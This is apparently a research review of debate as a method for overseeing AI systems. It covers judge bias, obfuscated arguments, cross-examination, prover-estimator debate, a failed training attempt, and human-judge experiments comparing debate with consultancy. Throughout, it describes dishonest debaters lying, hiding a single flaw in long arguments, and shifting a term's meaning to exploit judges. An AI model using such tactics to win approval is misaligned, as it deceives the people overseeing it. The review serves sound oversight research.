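A jury can outvote a biased judge if the other jurors don't share the bias. Suppose three judges each err 70% of the time on a different fifth of questions and 10% of the time elsewhere, and that they err independently. Where one judge is biased, the majority is wrong only 13.6% of the time, so honesty is the winning strategy on every question. If all three are biased on the same fifth, the majority there is wrong 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for a single judge. Voudouris, Witte and Akata likewise argue that diverse juries may reduce judge hacking, but that a shared bias survives a majority vote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that they left open how a jury's design should account for confidence, diversity, deliberation and a mix of people and AI models. On questions of value, a vote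 decides whose priorities count rather than correcting an error.

Developers could also choose judges who are less prone to bias. Irving and colleagues cite research in which measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias. Another study found less belief bias in people who were good at imagining alternative versions of an argument's premises. Such tests can find better judges, but the debaters will then train against the errors those judges still make.

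Practice and instructions may help too. The 2018 paper cites evidence that people score higher on science tests when the instructions direct them to what is known rather than what they believe. It reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure affects belief bias. Bowkis and colleagues also consider better interfaces and the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. They think these measures, along with selecting and training judges, will probably not be enough because human judgement is fundamentally limited, but they didn't test this.

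A judge's experience of human mistakes may be a poor guide to the mistakes AI systems make. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues say that AI systems can solve expert-level problems yet fail in unintuitive ways. A judge who has seen a system handle a difficult step well might reasonably but wrongly trust it with an easy one.

If nobody can make the judge reliable on some questions, it may be enough to know which ones. In the worked example, leaving out the last fifth would give a system that answers fewer questions but has no reason to lie about any of them. UK AISI suggests letting debaters block questions on which they think people are likely to be biased, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, by its researchers, discusses the idea. A debater about to lose would have a motive to claim bias, so someone or something would have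 to decide whether the claim was justified.

Judges can also decline to rule when they are unsure. When *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* kept only verdicts that people gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but this discarded more than 70% of the verdicts. Filtering by confidence helps least with beliefs like the one about 91, which the judge had no reason to doubt.

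Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. Suppose the question is who would win a long board game, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice says the game will last too long to tell. Bob then plays to win quickly while she plays to delay. If he wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her, and otherwise she has made her case. Few questions can be tested this clearly. Developers would notice if a system claimed ignorance so often that it was useless, but they might not notice when it confidently answered a question on which it should have admitted ignorance.

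## Arguments whose flaw no debater can find

A judge who never makes a mistake can still rule for a dishonest debater, because the judge relies on the honest debater to point out the flawed step. If the honest debater knows that a conclusion is false but not which step is wrong, the judge may examine a sound step instead. The 2018 theory avoided this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. A team at OpenAI encountered the problem in 2019 with human debaters.

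### From free argument to cross-examination

In these experiments, human experts stood in for capable AI systems. Two debaters argued before a judge who knew less physics, one defending the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other a wrong one. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say they aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

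Free exchanges of short messages didn't work reliably, even with bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand awkward questions, asked new ones to gain time, and repeated the most persuasive part of their case. The researchers therefore had each debater support an answer with a few short claims and object to some of the opponent's. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, which the debaters argued in the same way, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest claim.

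This structure created a new problem, because a dishonest debater could change the meaning of a term depending on which claim the opponent questioned. One dishonest argument concerned an iceberg with air trapped inside it, floating in a tub. The debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't change, or the ice alone, whose displacement increases without making the tub overflow. The debater meant the ice alone if the opponent questioned the increase, and the ice and the air together if the opponent questioned the overflow. The honest debater had about 250 characters to explain this switch to a judge who already found the subject confusing.

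The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question copies of the opponent, each as it was when it made a particular statement. A copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adjust its meaning to avoid an attack. If the copies all give the same meaning, the honest debater attacks whichever claim that meaning makes false. If they disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. A language model is easy to question this way, by running it again without the later messages. The human debaters couldn't be copied, so they went back and replayed the debate when an answer surprised the opponent.

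In the complexity analogy, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination was promising in practice, based on several examples rather than measured success rates.

Barnes and Christiano list later repairs in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). One replaced counting wins with a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence. If the right probability for a claim is 98%, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time, but the rule penalises that debater heavily in the other 2% of cases. Another repair let debaters argue about whether a set of individually true claims gave a misleading impression. They had no fix for one remaining problem.

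### A hundred steps, one of them wrong

Barnes ran into this problem early on while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, implied that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

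Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps. The argument needs every step to hold, and one is wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, but every step looks equally plausible to him. If he challenges one at random, he finds the wrong step 1 time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge correctly accepts the step he challenged, and Alice wins. Repeatedly narrowing the dispute to half of the remaining steps doesn't help, because Bob has to guess the right half about seven times in a row, which also works about 1 time in 100.

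Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Alice doesn't have to know where the flaw is either. She can pick a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, and supports both claims in the same way.

For example, suppose a coin is hidden under a cup and Alice wants to defend the false claim that 15 is prime. She claims first that the coin shows heads, and second that if it shows heads, 15 is prime. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So her second claim is false if the coin shows heads, and her first is false if it shows tails. Exactly one of the two is false, but nobody can say which. With more coins she can split these into four claims, then eight, and after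 seven rounds she has 128 claims, of which one is false. No judge would accept an argument about coins, but in a physics argument the uncertain subclaims can be relevant and sound natural.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, debaters could build such arguments for every physics question the team had been studying. This was one team working on one kind of question, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the debaters were people, who had to invent these arguments by hand.

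#### Why the judge can't distrust long arguments

Now suppose that Alice is honest and has a sound 100-step argument for a true conclusion. Bob lies and says there must be a mistake somewhere, although he can't tell where. An honest Bob said the same about the flawed argument, so the judge hears the same debate in both cases.

Checking steps at random hardly helps. Every step of the sound argument passes, and so do 99% of the steps of the flawed one. If the judge starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely, one successful check raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.3%, and ten raise it to 52.6%. The judge has to check 90 of the 100 steps to reach about 91%, which is most of the work that debate was supposed to save.

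Training rewards obfuscation if the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can find a flaw. But if the judge rejects all such arguments, training rewards baseless doubt, and a system can't win with a true claim that takes long to prove.

Honest debaters often can't avoid long arguments. An expert may know an answer from experience, through concepts that a layperson lacks, and spelling it out in steps a layperson can check may take far longer than the expert's own reasoning. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments. Each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a final claim to favour the honest side. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only 37% sure that they all hold.

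Sometimes the subject helps the judge tell which argument is flawed. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes too large to find by any known practical method. The honest debater applies a standard test to show that the number is not prime, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime, claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Nobody can say which claim is false without learning something about the factors. But the honest debater might persuade the judge that experts would notice a mistake in the proof, whereas nobody could be expected to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano saw no such obvious difference in the physics debates, and they point out that people have believed faulty proofs for years.

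A long argument can be trustworthy if its conclusion holds despite a few wrong steps. Suppose the conclusion of a 100-step argument fails only when at least 30 steps are wrong. If it does fail, ten random checks will find a wrong step about 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify arguments that are robust in this way, or short enough for random checks to find a single flaw. They thought that many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind. UK AISI's safety case for debate relies on somebody solving this problem.

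### Writing out every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided obfuscation by having Alice write out the whole argument at the start. Bob works through it and points to a step where he gets a different result, and the judge checks only that step. They call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. An honest debater needs to do little more than carry out the reasoning once. In the 100-step example, Bob checks all 100 steps and finds the wrong one.

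Some steps in a debate depend on human opinion, and people may disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, which should leave out studies with clear flaws. For each study, one debater, Alice, estimates how likely a person is to say that it has a clear flaw. If she says 75% and the other debater, Bob, objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

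Many small errors in these estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion, so the guarantee requires a limit on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If every estimate is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K × δ, where K is the Lipschitz constant. The number of human judgements grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. With K = 1, the published procedure draws about 20 million human judgements on the disputed step, so the theorem shows how this number grows but does not give a practical procedure. If human judgement on each step is fixed rather than variable, a constant number of judgements is enough, with no limit on sensitivity required.

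The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can predict very accurately what people would say about any step, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may overestimate AI systems' ability. The requirement that people could verify the whole written argument, given enough time, is more restrictive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation may be short in steps an AI system can judge but far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. For example, if an AI system reasons in 50 steps, and each must be split into 100 simpler ones three times over before a person can follow it, the human version has 50 million steps. The debaters could then explore only part of it, and Alice could again hide a flaw in the rest.

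### Making Alice find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) keeps the step-by-step narrowing but changes who has to locate an error. Alice is the prover, who breaks claims into smaller ones. Bob is the estimator, who only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a basic reward according to how well Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
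2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply a different probability for the current claim than the one he gave before, Alice gains or loses according to whether she named the direction of his error correctly.
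4. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong. It becomes the current claim, and steps 2 and 3 are repeated until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.
5. The person's verdict then replaces Bob's own probabilities as the standard.

In each round, Alice's reward is proportional to a × (t − p), and Bob loses what she gains. Bob's probability for the current claim is p, and a is +1 if Alice said p was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, t is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. In earlier rounds, t is drawn at random from Bob's new probabilities.

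In a single-round debate over the same flawed 100-step argument, Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 99% chance of being right. Alice has to pick a step and say whether 99% is too high or too low. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is right, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 when it is wrong. Her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Saying it is too high also gains her nothing on average. She gets no basic reward either, because Bob gave her conclusion no chance of being true, so he wins without finding the flaw.

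The general theorem is that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell from the truth. The extra computation is moderate only if she makes few subclaims at a time. In the proof, Bob's work includes a factor of q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten.

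#### The stability condition

A dishonest Bob can use the same answer against a sound argument. Alice's 100 steps are all correct, but he says that one of them is wrong and gives each a 99% chance of being right. Alice can object that his probability for any one step is too low, and gain 0.01. But Bob has moved a true conclusion from certain to impossible by understating each step's probability by only one percentage point.

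The theorem therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. In the 100-step argument, an error of 0.01 per step changes the conclusion's probability by 1, so ρ is 100.

An argument from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and 40 of 60 do. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. To guarantee ten errors while spreading them evenly, Bob would have to give each of the 40 a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. A person could expose an error of that size in the final round.

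Stability also determines how long training takes. If Alice splits claims into ten subclaims three times in a row, random challenges find a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. With stable arguments, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ³. If each claim needs only a majority of its ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 2 and ρ³ is 8, but if every subclaim must hold, ρ is 10 and ρ³ is 1,000, which is no better than challenging at random.

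The condition thus excludes long arguments in which every step matters, such as many mathematical proofs and exact calculations. Alice needs only one stable argument, but she must know the answers to its subclaims. If all her arguments are unstable, she loses even when she is right. This errs on the side of caution, because Bob can still defeat false conclusions that rest on unstable arguments. The paper suggests that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. It also argues that people should distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgements.

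The original 2025 preprint defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers who joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the definition given here. The corrected proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the true answers in advance, so nobody could run it. Experiments would have to determine whether ordinary training would produce such a Bob.

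### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI Summer Symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game. The questions were multiple-choice, came from the QuALITY benchmark, and were about passages of several thousand words. Alice and Bob both started as the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Larger AI models stood in for the human judge, voting several times on each final claim.

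Training lasted up to 100 rounds. In each round, Bob learned to bring his probabilities closer to the larger models' verdicts. Alice was updated only every fifth round, through reinforcement learning that rewarded her for finding subclaims Bob was wrong about and for reaching correct answers. Updating Bob more often was meant to keep him close to his best reply to her current strategy, as the theory requires.

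Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. The error in Bob's probabilities fluctuated without steady improvement, and his accuracy stayed at around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her policy barely changed from its starting point. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, Bob's probabilities stayed near 50%, although he could read the passage. An 8-billion-parameter version made just as little progress and took four days to complete 120 rounds.

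Guan and Hou conclude that each of the theory's main assumptions failed in practice. Bob wasn't well calibrated, Alice's decompositions weren't stable, the players didn't approach their best replies, and the judge's verdicts were too noisy to give a reliable reward. They see a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the experiment's small scale doesn't explain the failure.

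Their experiment can't establish this last point. Models that can't split a question sensibly or estimate whether a statement about a passage is true would fail at many training schemes, and even the larger versions were small by 2026 standards. The debates were also shallow, and nobody planted hidden flaws in them, so the study didn't test resistance to obfuscated arguments. According to the paper's abstract, agents learned to exploit the estimator or settled into uninformative play, but Alice hardly changed, so she can't have learned much exploitation. Guan and Hou found that setting up the right rewards was not enough to get small models started, and they don't regard this as a refutation. They recommend training Bob separately until his probabilities are reliable, and testing for obfuscation only after the basic game works.

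### The same argument without an opponent

Under direct judgement, a rater would see only Alice's 100 steps, and nobody would say that the conclusion was false. Barnes and colleagues compare this arrangement to paying a physicist based on how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. A rater with time to check ten steps at random would miss the flaw 90% of the time, and a reward model trained on such approvals would score similar arguments highly.

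If Bob knows where the flaw is, the judge in a debate can find it with a single check. If he doesn't, his ten best guesses are no better than the rater's, and the judge misses the flaw 90% of the time, as the rater does. Direct judgement therefore fails on obfuscated arguments and also on many others that a good opponent could have refuted.

Bob's protest at least warns the judge that something may be wrong, though a dishonest opponent would protest too. But the judge may still trust the false conclusion more than a careful rater would. A rater who has checked ten of the 100 steps knows that 90 remain. A judge who follows the usual rule, that an argument stands unless the opponent can show a flaw, may treat Bob's failure to show one as evidence that all 100 steps are sound.

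## Experiments with human judges

An opponent's objections help only if the judge uses them well. Researchers have tested whether people do, giving them anything from one written critique to a full debate. The measured gain depends on what each study compares debate with. If people chose the right one of two answers 75% of the time after a debate, that would be a large gain over guessing, but no gain over copying an AI system that is right 75% of the time.

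### One written critique

In the shortest form of debate, a model gives an answer, a critic points out a flaw, and a person judges the answer without seeing a reply to the critic. This fits easily into RLHF because the person still rates the answer, only with the critique as extra information.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The critiques exposed ordinary mistakes as well as flaws that people had planted in summaries written to mislead. However, the study counted flaws, and a person who finds more flaws may still choose the worse of two summaries. The researchers also found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge that they didn't express in their critiques, so a person who relies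 on the critiques could miss flaws that the model can detect.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI did the same for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They used RLHF to train a critic to describe bugs in model-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, human evaluators preferred the critic's comments to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases, and the critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless.

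The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a bug, and a critic flags 16 of those 20 but also 20 of the 80 sound programs. A reviewer who rejects every flagged program makes 24 mistakes (4 missed bugs and 20 false alarms), while one who approves everything makes 20. The critic is useful only to someone who can tell at least some of the false alarms from the real bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that people could do this to some extent, since those working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. A full debate would add a second model rewarded for showing that an alleged bug is harmless.

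### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Most of the early human debate experiments used stories from the QuALITY benchmark, which the debaters knew and the judge didn't. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, Julian Michael explains that researchers can test whether debate raises a non-expert to the level of an expert, but not whether it helps people judge answers that are beyond all human experts. In these experiments, anyone who has read the story counts as an expert. If debate raises the judge to that level, it might also raise real experts above their own.

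Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran the first two of these studies in 2022. In the first, people who knew a passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. Excerpts that a person had selected from the passage did make them more accurate. The second study added a round of counterarguments, and judges again did about as well without the arguments and counterarguments. Both studies used the most demanding comparison, a person answering the same question with no arguments.

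*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a 2023 paper by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University, reported a better result with longer, interactive debates. The debaters were also people, many of them from the university's debate team. They could reveal short quotations from the story, which the software verified, so the judge had some evidence that nobody could invent. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a consultancy, in which the judge questioned a single expert who argued for one answer. Debate had the higher accuracy even though consultancies ran longer. The judges' stated confidence also matched their accuracy better in debate.

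The study had no group of unaided judges. Such judges, with two possible answers and no story to read, would have been right about 50% of the time by guessing. Debate therefore probably helped a great deal, but the study measures only its 10-point advantage over consultancy.

Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of judges' errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, and 52% of those in consultancies to the consultant withholding the relevant evidence. They expect more skilled debaters to make fewer mistakes and more skilled consultants to hide evidence better, so debate's advantage should grow. Their comparison of human debaters with the weaker AI debaters of 2023 fits this prediction. But skill also helps dishonest debaters, and some of the honest debaters' "mistakes" might be failures to answer a lie that is hard to refute. In the 2019 physics debates, even strong debaters could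 not find the flaw in obfuscated arguments, whereas a sentence in the text usually settles a question about a story.

The researchers also note that their judges began with no strong opinion about the stories, so the study can't show whether debate overcomes prejudice. They expect that on some questions, both sides' best arguments will be too complex for the judge to follow, which would leave a stalemate.

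Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People who judged these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for unaided people, who had neither the story nor a debate. Because the unaided group lacked the story itself, the gain shows that two opposed models can convey what matters in a text without misleading the reader very often. It doesn't show that they can improve the judgement of somebody who already has all the material.

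Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, without telling them which answer was true. In one method, best-of-n sampling, a model acting as the judge picked the most convincing version of each speech. In another, a model criticised a draft so that the debater could revise it. The researchers compared 23 configurations of models and methods, and rated the debaters by how often they beat each other, as in chess. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger, because the optimisation helped the debater with the true answer more than the one with the false answer. The researchers measured this trend mostly with AI judges. The quotations plausibly explain the trend, since a debater who is right about a story has more genuine sentences to choose from. Letting the judge ask the debaters questions made little difference.

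### What consultancy measures

Consultancy has become the standard comparison for debate. A consultant tries to persuade the judge that one answer is right. A coin toss decides whether the consultant is assigned the right answer or a wrong one, and the judge doesn't know which.

In consultancy, a single model argues to a judge for an answer that is wrong half the time. Researchers use this setup to represent RLHF because a rater in RLHF also hears from only one side. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, training doesn't favour right answers, and the resulting model might behave much like the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use has the same structure, since a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer.

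Fabien Roger objected in 2024 that this comparison makes debate look better than it is. Forcing the consultant to defend a false answer half the time produces many false arguments that the model might never have made otherwise. Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the model chooses the answer it argues for. If a judge accepts a consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, the judge's accuracy depends on how often the consultant is right.

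| Consultant argues for the right answer | Accuracy of this judge | Accuracy of a judge who always agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | 65% | 50% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

The judge is equally gullible in every row. If debate gave 80% accuracy on the same questions, it would easily beat a consultant who picks an answer by coin toss, but lose to one who picks the right answer nine times out of ten.

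Training strengthens the objection because this judge accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones, so a consultant rewarded for acceptance would learn to choose the right answer. The outcome of RLHF would match the coin toss only on questions where raters accept falsehoods as readily as truths, and it would be worse where they accept falsehoods more readily.

But high accuracy under open consultancy can also mislead. A judge who always agrees reaches 90% with a consultant who is right 90% of the time, yet gives every answer the same reward, which provides no training signal. Training depends on the difference between accepting 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, which is the same in every row. Assigning the answers at random gives researchers enough wrong answers to measure this difference. Assigned consultancy therefore shows how judges treat lies, while open consultancy shows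 whether a person would do better by adding an opponent to a model that is usually right.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a study with AI judges, includes both assigned and open consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), call open consultancy the cleaner comparison because it has no critic and doesn't force anyone to argue for a falsehood. The human studies of debates about stories all either predate open consultancy or use assigned answers.

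### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5, which served as an open consultant. Half also read a one-turn debate, which consisted of one model-written argument for each answer.

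The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if there were no real difference). People who also read the debates were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. The debates may have helped a little, as the 4-point difference between the two groups is about 15 answers out of 384. But the participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer the model gave.

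Deferring to a model can even look like good oversight. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a language model answered exam questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. People who ended with the right answer had taken fewer turns (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when they hadn't talked to the model at all. This suggests that many answered the questions they knew and deferred on the rest. A person who knows 40% of the answers to four-choice questions and guesses the rest would score 55% on average. If the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, the person could reach 82%, higher than either alone, by copying its answers to the questions they don't know, without assessing its arguments or detecting any of its errors.

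In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answers and could research them online. Half also received research questions from GPT-4 that were meant to help them check its claims, but these gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing the research, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers attribute such effects to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's solution too much, and to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They warn that they tested only simple forms of help, so little can be concluded about debates with several turns. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, by Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, including Recchia (2026), examines free-form debate.

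In a 2024 study by Rein, language models debated about code before people with no coding experience, which widened the gap in ability between debaters and judges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that Rein also applied RLHF and that the findings were mostly negative.

Debate has given better results on claims about public controversies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, and had them judge factual claims after talking either to two AI advisers who argued opposite sides or to a single adviser. Debate beat the single adviser by 4% to 10%. It helped people with mainstream beliefs most, by up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims, and helped sceptics who had misjudged claims least, by 4.7%. The researchers also recorded what people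 thought beforehand, and found that debate made them more accurate on average than they had been unaided.

### Debates against mistaken beliefs

The most detailed evidence on prior beliefs comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited people online and kept 507 responses after excluding participants who rushed or failed an attention check. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules.

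One question concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the country paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. When the honest debater pointed to Concorde, the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

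Each participant first said whether people had developed supersonic aircraft, then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate and chose again. Comparing the two choices shows how each person's unaided judgement changed after the debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with the wrong general belief.

Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 41.3% were right the first time and 57.6% the second (p = .028, after correction for the number of tests). Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer and four gave up a right one. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. More people changed their minds than in debate, but 16 moved to the right answer and 18 away from it. Even so, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in debate.

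The comparison between the two groups is weaker than it appears from these figures. The debate group happened to start 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. It finished 8.9 points ahead, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Roger's objection also applies here, because the consultant argued for the false statement half the time.

#### What 57.6% shows

Guessing between two statements gives 50%. The 53 right answers out of 92 (57.6%) are compatible with guessing, since the margin of error runs from about 47% to 68%. The significant finding is the improvement on 41.3%, which was below 50% because the false statements were plausible and many participants started with a misconception. Debate corrected much of the effect of these misconceptions, but the results from these 92 people don't show that it made anyone a reliable judge.

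Two other groups in the same study read debates and answered alone before discussing the question with others. One group's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, and the other's from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither gain is statistically significant by itself, and both are smaller than the headline gain of 16 points. But across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. So debate probably brings people above chance on these questions, with a typical gain nearer 10 points than 16.

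An accuracy of 58.6% would be poor for someone relying on a single verdict. It could be enough for training if the errors were random, but the results broken down by prior belief show that they aren't.

| Condition | General belief beforehand | People | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
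| Debate, same question | Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, same question | Wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, related question | Correct | 41 | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Debate, related question | Wrong | 48 | 31.3% | 47.9% |

People who started with the wrong general belief gained most from debate on the same question, whereas Rahman and colleagues found the opposite. Beliefs about the pandemic are probably stronger and harder to shift than beliefs about exascale computers. The mistaken group here also had more room to improve, and no change within a single group is significant after correction, so the contrast is only suggestive.

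Even after the debate, the mistaken group chose the false statement 55.6% of the time, so a debater trained with such judges would do better by lying. If the figures in the table are typical, the false statement would win most debates on any topic where more than about 78% of judges held the wrong general belief. Debate raises that threshold. Before the debate, when people with the correct belief were right only 61.7% of the time, it would have been about 28%.

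#### Related questions

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects the underlying misconception or only the answer to one question. After the debate about American policy, some participants answered a question about an accident in 2000 instead. Of these participants, 50.6% were right before the debate and 58.4% after it. The second figure is not significantly above chance, and the two questions differed, so one may have been easier.

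The researchers take the similarity between 58.4% and the 57.6% on the same question as a sign that the benefit carries over. It may, but the uncertainty in the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the results would fit about as well with the benefit not carrying over at all.

#### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues simulated juries by combining the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. When they weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, the share of groups that were right rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). With a simple majority vote, the share rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The two methods differed by only two groups out of 72 after the debate, which gives little reason to prefer weighted votes.

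A vote of three should do about this well, since the majority is right 64.8% of the time if each member is independently right 60% of the time. The vote also preserved shared mistakes, as jury theory predicts. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time when most members had started with the correct general belief, and 44.4% of the time when most had started with the wrong one.

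Real discussion, like consultancy, made people more confident but not measurably more accurate. The 127 people in the human discussion groups talked for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

#### How far the debates resemble real ones

The debaters in this study had to defend the statement they received and keep to the matching general belief, so the dishonest debater in the supersonic example had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. A debater free to choose its lie could have admitted that Concorde flew and misrepresented only American policy, which fewer judges would have noticed. The study therefore found gains when debaters told ordinary lies, not the most effective ones available.

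The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. Some are open to dispute, such as the general belief, which they count as correct, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. Many readers would consider this an exaggeration. They also note that the questions are hard only because people lack the facts. Nobody had to follow a long chain of reasoning, so the debates could hardly have contained obfuscated arguments.

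The debaters had no verified quotations either, so a participant who had never heard of Concorde had to choose which model to believe without them. That may be why these judges ended so far below the 84% and 88% in the debates about stories, though the questions and participants also differed. No group read a neutral account of the topic instead of a debate, so some of the gain could have come from learning facts. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, selected excerpts likewise helped the judges, although arguments did not.

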